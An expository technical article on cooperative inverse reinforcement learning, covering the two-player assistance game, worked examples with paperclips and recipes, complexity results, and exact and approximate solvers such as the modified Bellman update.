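# Computational methods for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

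## What problem do the robot and the human share?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine who work towards one goal that only the person knows. The model is a game with two players, called "the human" and "the robot". Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The robot has to act while it is still working out what that is from the human's actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of building machines whose actions serve the values of the people around them. Computing good behaviour for the two players is much harder than defining the game, and the methods for doing so build on a few older ideas about decisions under uncertainty.

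### Decisions, beliefs and demonstrations

The standard model of a machine that makes a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the simplest kind is a table that lists an action for each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third as much as the same reward now.

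Often the machine cannot see the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it receives only observations that depend on the state, and it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each candidate by the chance that the candidate would have produced the latest observation, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. A policy for a POMDP can therefore map beliefs to actions. This extra generality makes POMDPs harder to solve than MDPs. Computers can solve MDPs in polynomial time, whereas POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, as Hadfield-Menell (2021) recalls in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. They are therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory.

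Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that someone's observed behaviour maximises, whereas planning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Bayesian versions of IRL therefore return a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. Most of them also allow for human error by assuming that a person picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at large β the person almost always picks the best action.

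### What a robot misses when it only watches

One approach to the alignment problem is to rely on IRL alone, so that the robot watches people, learns what they want, and pursues it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in this plan and illustrated both with examples involving coffee.

A robot that observes someone in the morning will correctly infer that the person wants coffee. If it then adopts the human's reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, when it should be trying to get coffee for the person. Giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, fixes this. Learning about the human then makes the robot better at pursuing the objective it already has.

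This repair predates 2016. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that shares its user's objective but doesn't know what it is. In the paper's hidden-goal MDP, the user picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and then the user and assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the state and the user's actions but not the goal, and it tries to maximise the user's total reward. The user's policy, whether good or bad, is a fixed part of the model, like the states and the transition rule.

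The plan's other fault is harder to repair, and it remains if the human's policy is fixed. IRL normally assumes *expert demonstration*, meaning that the human maximises reward as if no robot were learning from the behaviour. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make it. A person who knows that the robot is watching might explain the steps, show it where the spare beans are, or demonstrate what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. This extra effort is worthwhile only because it makes the robot more useful later, and the human can weigh that benefit only if the model lets the human choose how to act. CIRL therefore models the human as a player rather than as part of the environment.

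### The definition of the game

A CIRL game, in the definition of 2016, has the following parts:

- S, the set of states of the world;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot, which may differ;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ follows state s after the two players' actions;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ, together with a reward function r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), so that fixing θ fixes what the human wants;
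- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over the first state and the reward parameter;
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

Play begins with a draw of s₀ and θ from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ, which then stays the same for the whole game. At every step the players observe the state, choose their actions, earn the reward r and see what the other one did. The human's policy πᴴ may use θ and everything that has happened so far. The robot's policy πᴿ may use only what has happened so far. A single number measures how well the two policies work together:

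J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The average E is taken over the draws from P₀ and T and over any randomness in the policies. The optimal policy pair is the one with the highest J. J includes no bonus for teaching or learning, so if the human teaches in an optimal pair, it is because teaching raises the sum of rewards. This is also why the name includes the word "cooperative". As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, the robot faces an IRL problem, and the human has a reason to make that problem easier.

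It is easy to overlook that the robot earns the reward without seeing it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the consequence that the robot may still be unsure, at the very end, how much reward it has produced. Since θ has no influence on the transitions either, the human's actions are the robot's only evidence about θ beyond the prior and the first state. After an action aᴴ in state s, the robot's belief b changes to

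b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) × b(θ)

The robot updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, with the human's policy as the likelihood. This likelihood depends only on s and θ if the human's choice does; otherwise it also depends on the history. What an action implies about θ therefore depends on what the human would have done under every other value of θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this as a distinctive feature of these games. If the human changes policy, the same action can be evidence for a different θ. This is the main reason that choosing the two policies one at a time cannot be relied on to produce the best pair.

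*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists "assistance game" and "assistance POMDP" as alternative names for the CIRL game, and most algorithmic papers from 2026 use "assistance game". The abbreviation CIRL is also used for other problems. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) use it for *convex* IRL, a formulation that Ng and Russell proposed in 2000. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it stands for *constrained* IRL, in which an algorithm learns from expert demonstrations while respecting constraints fixed in advance. Neither problem has a second player who acts and adapts. Confusion is most likely with numerical methods, because a master's thesis, *Provable Convergence Guarantees for Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyses an algorithm called NPG-CIRL. This is a primal-dual method,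 which updates the original variables and the multipliers of the constraints together. It solves the constrained problem, and its guarantees do not apply to the two-player game.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game to show that expert demonstration can be suboptimal. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human moves first and makes two items. The robot sees which two, then makes a much larger batch, and the game ends. If (p, q) means p paperclips and q staples, the human can choose (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), and the robot can choose (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0). The robot therefore makes more items in total when it makes some of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, so a batch is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. Every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and there is no discounting.

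The robot's move is simpler to analyse because the robot will learn nothing more and the reward is linear in θ, so only the mean of its belief, m, matters. On average, the staple batch is worth 90(1 − m), the mixed batch 50 and the paperclip batch 90m. The robot should make staples when m is below 4/9, paperclips when m is above 5/9, and the mixed batch in between.

Now suppose that the human gives an expert demonstration. The human makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. (At exactly 1/2 all three choices are worth the same, and the expert in the example picks one of each.) A robot that sees two staples concludes that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1/2. The mean of its belief is 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. The two players end up with 92 staples or 92 paperclips. The cases above and below 1/2 mirror each other, which gives

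J = 2 × ∫ 92θ dθ (θ from 1/2 to 1) = 92 × (1 − 1/4) = 69.

That result hides a mistake near the middle of the range. When θ = 0.49, the human barely prefers staples. The expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot responds with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead made one of each, worth 1, the robot would infer that θ is 1/2 and respond with the mixed batch, worth 50. The human would lose 0.02 on the first move and gain 4.1 on the second.

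To find out how far this reasoning extends, compare the three possible totals. One of each from the human, followed by the mixed batch, makes 51 paperclips and 51 staples, and these are worth 51 whatever θ is. All staples are worth 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ exceeds 41/92. All paperclips are worth 92θ, which is less than 51 when θ is below 51/92. The human's best decision rule (the table that assigns an action to each value of θ) is therefore (0, 2) below 41/92, (1, 1) from 41/92 to 51/92, and (2, 0) above. The robot's replies stay the same, and they remain the best replies to the new rule. The pair is worth

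J = 2 × ∫ 92θ dθ (θ from 51/92 to 1) + ∫ 51 dθ (θ from 41/92 to 51/92) ≈ 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27.

For comparison, a robot that knew θ from the start would need no signals. Each player would simply make the batch that suits θ best, and the robot would switch to the mixed batch between 4/9 and 5/9. The human's items contribute the first integral below, and the robot's contribute the rest:

J = 2 × ∫ 2θ dθ (θ from 1/2 to 1) + 2 × ∫ 90θ dθ (θ from 5/9 to 1) + ∫ 50 dθ (θ from 4/9 to 5/9) ≈ 1.50 + 62.22 + 5.56 = 69.28.

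Under expert demonstration, the team loses about 0.28 because the robot does not know θ. The optimal policy pair recovers about 98 per cent of this loss. It cannot recover the rest because the human has to give up some reward to signal. At θ = 51/92, about 0.554, the human would lose 0.109 by making one of each, and the robot's better-chosen batch would gain the same amount. Between that point and 5/9, the mixed batch would still be the right one for the robot to make, but the human would lose more by signalling this than the robot's batch would gain.

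A rule that gives the robot more information about θ can still be worth less. To illustrate the robot's inference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use another rule, in which the human makes two staples for θ below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip for θ up to 2/3, and two paperclips beyond that. Because it divides the range into equal thirds, this rule gives the robot as much information about θ, in the information-theoretic sense, as any use of three actions can. Yet with the robot's best replies it is worth only 92 × (1 − 4/9) + 51/3 ≈ 68.11, less than the expert demonstration, which ignores the robot. The human makes one of each far too often, and the robot then makes mixed batches for people with a clear preference. Research on optimal teaching treats fast learning as the objective, whereas the value of learning in a CIRL game is exactly the amount it adds to J.

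The example proves that expert demonstration is not always a best response to a robot that expects it. A best response is the policy that earns the most against the other player's fixed policy. The example does not show how large the effect is in general, and here it is only 0.27 on a base of 69, or 0.4 per cent.

The result may also depend partly on how the game is set up. One referee of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) asked whether it depends on the human and the robot having different actions. In this game it does, because if both could choose from the same three batches, the best batch for the human to make would also be the best one for the robot, and the robot could reach the full-information value by copying. Different actions are not necessary in general, however. In the same paper's grid experiments, the human and the robot have the same moves, and instructive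 demonstrations still work better than expert ones because a single efficient path reveals little about the rest of the map.

Both players are assumed to know the distribution of θ because the human must predict what the robot will conclude from an action in order to choose an informative one, and that conclusion generally depends on the robot's initial belief. Another referee found this assumption strange, since the human simply has a preference and only the robot seems to need a prior. The assumption matters little in the office game. The thresholds 41/92 and 51/92 come from comparing 51 with 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which doesn't involve the prior, and the robot's replies are best under almost any prior. The referee's objection is stronger for longer games, where beliefs shift over many steps and a human who is wrong about the robot's initial belief could misjudge every signal.

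### Planning for two, planning for one, and learning to coordinate

"Solving" a CIRL game can mean solving any of three problems, and an algorithm for one may be useless for another.

Computing the optimal pair is a problem for a single planner who knows the whole definition of the game and chooses both policies before the human sees θ. For the office game, the solution is the figure of 69.27. Trying every pair soon becomes impractical. Even if θ is rounded to ten values, the human has 3¹⁰ decision rules and the robot has 3³ ways of replying, which gives about 1.6 million pairs for a game with two moves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the task reduces to a POMDP with one decision-maker, which is far easier than planning for a general team whose members hold different information. They also warned that finding the optimal pair is not the same as solving the game, since no one can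 program the human. An optimal pair shows what the two could achieve if they agreed on everything beforehand.

Finding the robot's best response means taking the human's policy as fixed, whether it comes from data, psychology or an assumption, and optimising only the robot's policy. The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues is a problem of this kind, as is the usual use of IRL, where the robot infers θ as if the human were an expert and then acts on the result. This task is narrower than optimising both policies, but it can still be hard. Fern and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete in their model even when actions have no random effects. Optimising only the robot's policy also limits the value that can be reached. In the office game, the robot's best response to an expert is worth 69, and a faster or more exact algorithm cannot gain the missing 0.27 because that would require changing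 the human's policy. This limit doesn't matter if people behave like the fixed model, since the robot then needs only the best response to that model.

The remaining problem is coordination when nobody plans for both sides. The human and the robot each adjust their own policy from experience, and the two policies have to end up working together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from the computational one. It first studies an imaginary "meta-player" who picks both policies, then lets the human and the robot learn separately. Its setting differs from the 2016 definition in that the human's θ can change from round to round and the robot sees the reward after each round, which gives it a second source of evidence besides the human's actions.

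Independent learners can get stuck even in the office game. An expert demonstrator makes one of each, (1, 1), only when θ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero. The robot's reply to (1, 1) then has no effect on its average reward, so a robot trained with such a human could have learned any reply. Suppose it learned to answer (1, 1) with 90 paperclips. The values of J are then as follows.

| | Robot answers (1, 1) with (50, 50) | Robot answers (1, 1) with (90, 0) |
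|---|---|---|
| Human gives expert demonstrations | 69 | 69 |
| Human plays (1, 1) for θ from 41/92 to 51/92 | 69.27 | 68.73 |

The top right-hand cell is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. If the human starts to signal, the robot misreads the signal and J falls to 68.73. If the robot changes its reply, J stays at 69. This equilibrium is worth less than the optimal pair. Hadfield-Menell uses a different game, set on a grid with lava, to prove that an equilibrium can be suboptimal, and adds that a game can have several optimal pairs in which the robot reads the same behaviour in opposite ways. If two players each learn their half of a different optimal pair, they may do badly together even though neither has made a planning mistake.

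## How can the game be solved exactly?

A single planner who chooses both players' policies in advance has a far easier search in a CIRL game than in a general team problem, because the human player already knows everything about the game.

### The worst case for a team

A CIRL game is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), which is a POMDP with a team in place of the single agent. Each team member gets its own observations and chooses its own actions, and all members share one reward. In a CIRL game, the team has two members, and only one of them observes θ.

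Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can guess a solution and check it in exponential time. It is provably larger than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for Dec-POMDPs. An exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, where the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Exact methods for ordinary POMDPs need only exponential time.

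The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles can cover a huge grid so that neighbouring tiles always match. In the team version, each agent sees one of two randomly chosen positions on the grid and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for instance if the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't match. Because neither agent knows which position the other saw, the team can be sure of losing no points only if both agents' policies encode the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Finding such policies is as hard as solving the puzzle. Accepting an approximate solution doesn't remove the difficulty in general, as *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) notes.

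Each agent in this construction has to guess what the other one saw. In a CIRL game, only the robot has to guess, because the human sees θ as well as everything the robot sees.

### A coordinator who knows what both players know

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) presents a general method for using the information that team members have in common. In its introductory example, two controllers each see a shared signal and a private signal, then pick an action. Every signal and action has two possible values. A controller's strategy assigns an action to each of the four signal combinations, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs to compare.

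A coordinator who sees only the shared signal could give each controller a prescription, which is a table that assigns an action to each private signal. Each controller has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. The coordinator can search for the best pair separately for each of the two values of the shared signal, which takes 16 + 16 = 32 evaluations instead of 256. This search still finds the best pair of full strategies, because a full strategy is one prescription for each value of the shared signal.

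When decisions unfold over time, the same idea takes five steps:

1. Separate what all the players know at each moment from what only one of them knows.
2. Introduce a fictitious coordinator who sees the common information and issues a prescription to every player.
3. Treat the coordinator's task as a POMDP. Its hidden state combines the state of the world with the players' private information, its actions are the prescriptions, and its observations are whatever becomes common knowledge.
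4. Show that the coordinator's problem and the team's problem are equivalent. Every player has the common information and can work out what the coordinator would prescribe, so the team can carry out the coordinator's strategy without a real coordinator. In the other direction, any set of strategies for the players defines a strategy for the coordinator with the same value.
5. Solve the POMDP and read off the players' policies.

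Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this construction to CIRL games. Both players see the state and each other's actions, so these are common information and only θ is private. The human's prescription is a decision rule δ, while the robot's is a single action because it has no private information. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S| × |Θ| possible values. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include each player's observation history, which gets longer at every step. The private information in a CIRL game doesn't grow because θ is drawn only once.

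This also determines how much the robot needs to remember. A POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the belief. The coordinator sees s, so its belief concerns only θ, and the robot shares that belief because it sees exactly what the coordinator sees. Hence there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot acts on the current state and its belief, and the human acts on these two and θ. Such a belief is called a sufficient statistic because it keeps all the information relevant to the decision. If the coordinator has prescribed δ and the human takes action aᴴ, the robot only has to discard every θ for which δ prescribes a different action and rescale the remaining probabilities to update its belief.

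The cost of the reduction lies in the coordinator's actions. Each one combines a decision rule with a robot action, so there are

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

of them. Take a cooking game in which the human wants one of six recipes, and each player can add either of two ingredients or do nothing. The human has 3⁶ = 729 decision rules and the robot has three actions, which makes 729 × 3 = 2,187 actions for the coordinator at every step. A seventh recipe would triple the number.

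### A recursion in which beliefs depend on values

The reduction of 2016 also assumes a perfectly rational human. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, a paper of 2017, replaces this with a human who usually, but not always, picks the better action. The human in this model sees the robot's move before choosing, since people can often predict a robot's action once it has begun. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the total reward that the team can expect after these two actions when the robot's belief is b and the true parameter is θ. Four relations tie the game together:

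- the human picks aᴴ with probability π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ));
- the robot's next belief is b′(θ) ∝ π(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) × b(θ);
- the robot picks the aᴿ that maximises the average of Q over θ and aᴴ;
- Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ × the average of Q at the next state s′, the next belief b′ and the players' next actions.

The last of these is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of acting now through the value of acting one step later. A computer can normally solve one by working backwards from the end of the game. Here, however, the value of a human action depends on the robot's next belief, b′, which depends on how likely the human would be to take that action under each θ, and these likelihoods depend in turn on the values. The human in the model is pedagogic, because they consider an action's effect on b′ when choosing it. The robot is pragmatic,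 because it interprets the action as one chosen in this way. Because of this circular dependence, each backward step has to find a fixed point, a set of values and interpretations that reproduces itself when put through the equations. Several fixed points may exist, and the recursion does not determine which one the players will use.

### The human's best action for a fixed robot plan

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this circularity by fixing the robot's plan first. A plan σ = (aᴿ, v) consists of the robot's current action aᴿ and a rule v that assigns a follow-up plan to each possible human action. If chance affects the next state, the follow-up plan can also depend on that state. The plan specifies the robot's response to each human action without referring to the robot's beliefs,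 so finding the human's best reply is an ordinary calculation.

The method uses α-vectors, a standard device from POMDP planning. An α-vector lists the value of one plan for each possible hidden state, here each pair (s, θ). The plan's value at belief b is the average of these numbers, weighted by b. A finite set of α-vectors describes the best achievable value at every belief, because the planner can always take the plan with the highest average (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011, *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*).

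Suppose the vectors for all follow-up plans are known. If the coordinator prescribes the rule δ and the robot follows σ, the value at state s and belief b is

V(δ, σ) = Σ_θ b(θ) × [ r(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ) α_v(δ(θ))(s′, θ) ]

where α_v(δ(θ)) is the vector of the follow-up plan that v assigns to the human's action. The coordinator wants the highest V over all δ and σ together. A joint maximum can be taken one player at a time: for every σ, find the best δ, and then compare the results across all σ. The order makes no difference to the answer.

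For a fixed σ, the maximum over δ falls apart into small pieces. The term for a given θ contains only one entry of the decision rule, δ(θ), and changing that entry affects no other term. So instead of comparing whole tables, the planner can find the best action for each θ separately:

α_σ(s, θ) = max over aᴴ of [ r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ) ]

This is the modified Bellman update. (In Malik and colleagues' version, r is outside the maximum because the reward depends only on the state and θ.) The update does not depend on the belief. The probability b(θ) multiplies the whole bracket and is never negative, so an action that is best for θ at one belief is best at every belief. One vector for each robot plan therefore still suffices, and the coordinator only has to choose among the robot's own actions. In the game with six recipes, this reduces the number of actions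 from 2,187 to 3.

Malik and colleagues proved that value iteration with this update still finds an optimal policy pair, and that the update reduces the time and memory needed for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. In the office game with θ rounded to ten values, the modified update doesn't have to check all 1.6 million policy pairs. It checks the robot's 27 ways of replying and, for each one, finds the best of the three human actions for each value of θ.

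The modified update avoids missing the optimal pair of policies because it computes the human's best reply to every robot plan that might still be useful. Alternating best responses, a similar procedure in which each player in turn adapts to the other's current policy, keeps only one robot plan. It ends at an equilibrium, as Nayyar and colleagues point out, and may miss the optimal pair.

In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) extended the argument from two players to chains of command in which each player knows everything that the players below know. A CIRL game corresponds to a chain of two, with the human at the top and the robot at the bottom. They proved that a planner can maximize over one player at a time along the chain, and can choose an action for each private history separately, without losing optimality. One decision stage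 then takes time proportional to the number of players, information states and actions, whereas a search over joint decision rules would take doubly exponential time.

### One backup by hand

A backup is one backward step of value iteration, and a small game is enough to show one in full. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two pieces of bread, or soup, which takes one piece of bread and one tomato. The human adds one ingredient, bread or tomato, and then the robot adds one. Both earn 1 if the result is what the human wanted and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.

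The calculation starts with the robot's move, which is the last. Each possible move has a vector of two values, the first for a human who wants a sandwich and the second for one who wants soup. If the human has added bread, the robot can add more bread, which has the vector (1, 0), or tomato, which has (0, 1). If the human has added tomato, adding bread has the vector (0, 1), and adding another tomato has (0, 0), since two tomatoes make neither dish.

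Now step back to the human's move. A robot plan specifies a reply to bread and a reply to tomato, so there are four plans. Take the plan that answers both with bread. A human who wants a sandwich gets 1 by starting with bread and 0 by starting with tomato, and the maximum is 1. A human who wants soup gets 0 by starting with bread, because the robot then makes a sandwich, and 1 by starting with tomato. The maximum is again 1, so the vector of this plan is (1, 1). The other plans work out in the same way:

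| Reply to bread | Reply to tomato | Rational human: sandwich, soup | Noisy human (β = 2): sandwich, soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread | bread | 1, 1 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| tomato | bread | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| bread | tomato | 1, 0 | 0.88, 0 |
| tomato | tomato | 0, 1 | 0, 0.88 |

With a rational human, the plan in the top row is at least as good as the others for both dishes, so the planner can discard the rest. The human's decision rule is to choose the ingredient with the highest value for each dish, which is bread for a sandwich and tomato for soup. The standard update would have reached the same result by checking all 16 pairs of the four decision rules and four plans.

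An expert demonstrator does worse here. Someone cooking soup alone has no reason to prefer starting with either ingredient, so suppose the expert starts with each one half of the time. If both dishes are equally likely, a robot that sees bread assigns a probability of 2/3 to the sandwich and adds more bread. The team therefore fails whenever the human wants soup but starts with bread, and succeeds only 75 per cent of the time. The robot responds in the same way as in the optimal pair, so the improvement from 75 to 100 per cent comes entirely from the human never starting soup with bread.

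### A human who makes mistakes

The maximum in the update assumes that the human always takes the best action. Malik and colleagues also give a version in which the human chooses each action with a probability π that depends on the values of all the available actions. The bracket in the modified update is the value of a human action. If Q(aᴴ) stands for that value, the update becomes

α_σ(s, θ) = Σ over aᴴ of π(aᴴ | Q) × Q(aᴴ)

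A common choice for the human's policy is π(aᴴ | Q) ∝ exp(β Q(aᴴ)), as in the 2017 recursion, but the update works with any rule that turns values into probabilities. There is no need to solve for a fixed point, because the robot's plan determines the values, which in turn determine the human's behaviour.

The last column of the table shows the results of this version for the small game with β = 2. When one action is worth 1 and the other 0, the human picks the better one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The first plan now succeeds 88 per cent of the time whichever dish the human wants. The second plan always fails to make a sandwich, but it completes the soup after either opening, so the human's mistakes do no harm. Neither plan is better for both dishes, so the robot's choice now depends on its belief. If the probability of soup is above 0.88, the robot should follow the second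 plan, and otherwise the first.

The proof that the update preserves optimality relies on the maximum, so it covers only the rational human. With a noisy human, a better reply to a mistake can make the team worse off. Suppose the robot found a way to recover 0.2 of the reward after the wrong opening. The human would then be less averse to that opening and choose it 17 per cent of the time instead of 12, so the average reward would fall from 0.881 to 0.866. A follow-up plan that is worse in every situation can therefore belong to the best overall plan, provided the robot would carry it out. Value iteration routinely discards such plans to save memory, which is harmless when the human is rational but can remove the best solution when the human is noisy.

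### What stays exponential

The modified update removes the number of reward parameters from the exponent. The number of human actions remains there, because a plan needs a follow-up for each of them. If there are N follow-up plans, there are

|Aᴿ| × N^|Aᴴ|

plans one step longer. With three actions for each player, this gives 3 plans of one step, 81 of two steps, about 1.6 million of three steps and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ of four steps. Discarding plans that are never best slows the growth considerably in practice. Pineau and colleagues report that for ordinary POMDPs it then often looks singly instead of doubly exponential in the horizon.

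The difficulty extends beyond value iteration. Even in a one-round game, the number of robot policies is exponential in the number of human actions, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best value unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes planning over beliefs as still too slow to do while a robot interacts with someone, and instead considers a special class of games that can be solved with one round of best responses.

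### Approximate solvers with the same update

Larger games require approximation, and Malik and colleagues adapted two well-known POMDP solvers. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) keeps a finite set of beliefs and only the vector of the best plan at each belief, so there are never more vectors than beliefs. The algorithm alternates between improving the vectors and adding new beliefs, which it finds by simulating the game. The adapted version replaces the fixed observation probabilities of a POMDP with the human's response to the robot's plan.

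Its error is at most

(R_max − R_min) × ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and ε is the greatest distance from any belief that can arise in the game to the nearest stored one. (The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.) This is the same bound that Pineau and colleagues proved for ordinary POMDPs. Malik and colleagues had to deal with one complication, that the human's behaviour changes from step to step with the robot's plan. They treated each step as a separate POMDP whose hidden state includes the follow-up plan.

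The bound guarantees that the error vanishes as the stored beliefs become denser, but it is of little use for estimating the error in a typical run. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, the bound equals 400ε, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require every belief that can arise to lie within 0.00025 of a stored one. The bound also assumes that each backup is exact at the stored beliefs. An exact backup takes little computation in an ordinary POMDP, because the planner can pick the best follow-up for each observation separately. In a CIRL game, however, the human's choice depends on all the follow-ups, so an exact backup has to consider them in combination. Even at one belief, this requires solving a one-round game of the kind that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved hard.

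POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) builds a tree of possible histories instead of storing vectors. It estimates the value of each robot action by simulating the rest of the game many times, with an exploration bonus that makes it try rarely sampled actions. The method works well with many states, but every action adds a branch to the tree, so it is poorly suited to the coordinator's 2,187 actions.

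In the adapted version, only the robot's actions branch in this way. Each simulation draws a θ from the robot's belief. The tree stores a separate value estimate for each human action under each θ, and the simulated human chooses using the estimates for the θ drawn. As the number of simulations grows, these estimates and the estimated value of the game approach their true values. After N visits to a point in the tree, the average error there is on the order of log(N)/N. This guarantee is also asymptotic, so it does not bound the error for a fixed number of simulations.

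### The cooking experiments of 2018

Malik and colleagues tested all three methods on cooking games. At each step, the human and the robot can each add one unit of any ingredient or do nothing. They earn 1 if they complete the recipe the human wants, and the robot starts with equal probabilities for all recipes. The table below gives the running times for exact value iteration with two ingredients. Its second column gives the number of coordinator actions from the formula above.

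| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.448 s | 0.071 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.546 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.158 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.219 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.307 s |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a machine with 16 GB. The limit came so abruptly because the coordinator's number of plans grows quickly with the number of recipes. Before pruning, the coordinator has 43 million two-step plans with three recipes and 3.5 billion with four, whereas the robot alone has 81 in both cases.

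Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did, as expected if the number of human actions stays in the exponent. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

Each version of PBVI had one hour to run. With three or four ingredients, both reached the highest possible value, 0.9025, which is the value of a reward of 1 two steps ahead at γ = 0.95. With five ingredients, the standard version found no value above 0, while the adapted version reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven. When Malik and colleagues varied the number of recipes instead, even the adapted version performed less well, reaching 0.679 with four recipes, compared with 0.451 for the standard version.

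They compared the tree-search methods after 30,000 simulations and included a third competitor, FV-POMCP, a tree search designed for teams whose members can all see each other's behaviour. With two recipes, plain POMCP did poorly beyond four ingredients, and only the adapted version could solve the games with six and seven. With four ingredients and four recipes the differences were smaller:

| Method | Average value |
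|---|---|
| POMCP | 0.429 ± 0.183 |
| FV-POMCP | 0.511 ± 0.124 |
| Adapted POMCP | 0.631 ± 0.221 |

The ranges overlap, so this case is weaker evidence than the larger games, where the other methods failed. In a second test, a human steers a simulated Mars rover for part of the day, and the rover must choose rocks by itself for the rest. Once the rover could take more than one step per turn, both competing methods ran out of memory. The adapted version found the optimal policy for two steps each within two hours.

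The largest of these games had about 10¹⁰ states, which is large for a planner guaranteed to converge to the optimal value. But the games had only a handful of recipes and a complete, known model of the kitchen. Malik and colleagues described the high-dimensional, continuous real world as far out of reach. They expected the update to carry over to faster solvers of the same two families. Later work has combined tree search with neural networks.

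### Signals that emerge from the solutions

In the solutions to these games, the human's actions can signal what the human wants. Malik and colleagues describe a game with two recipes: a sandwich of one meat and two bread, and a soup of one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot first makes meat. At the same time, a human who wants soup makes tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a move if the human were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the human wants a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have made tomatoes.

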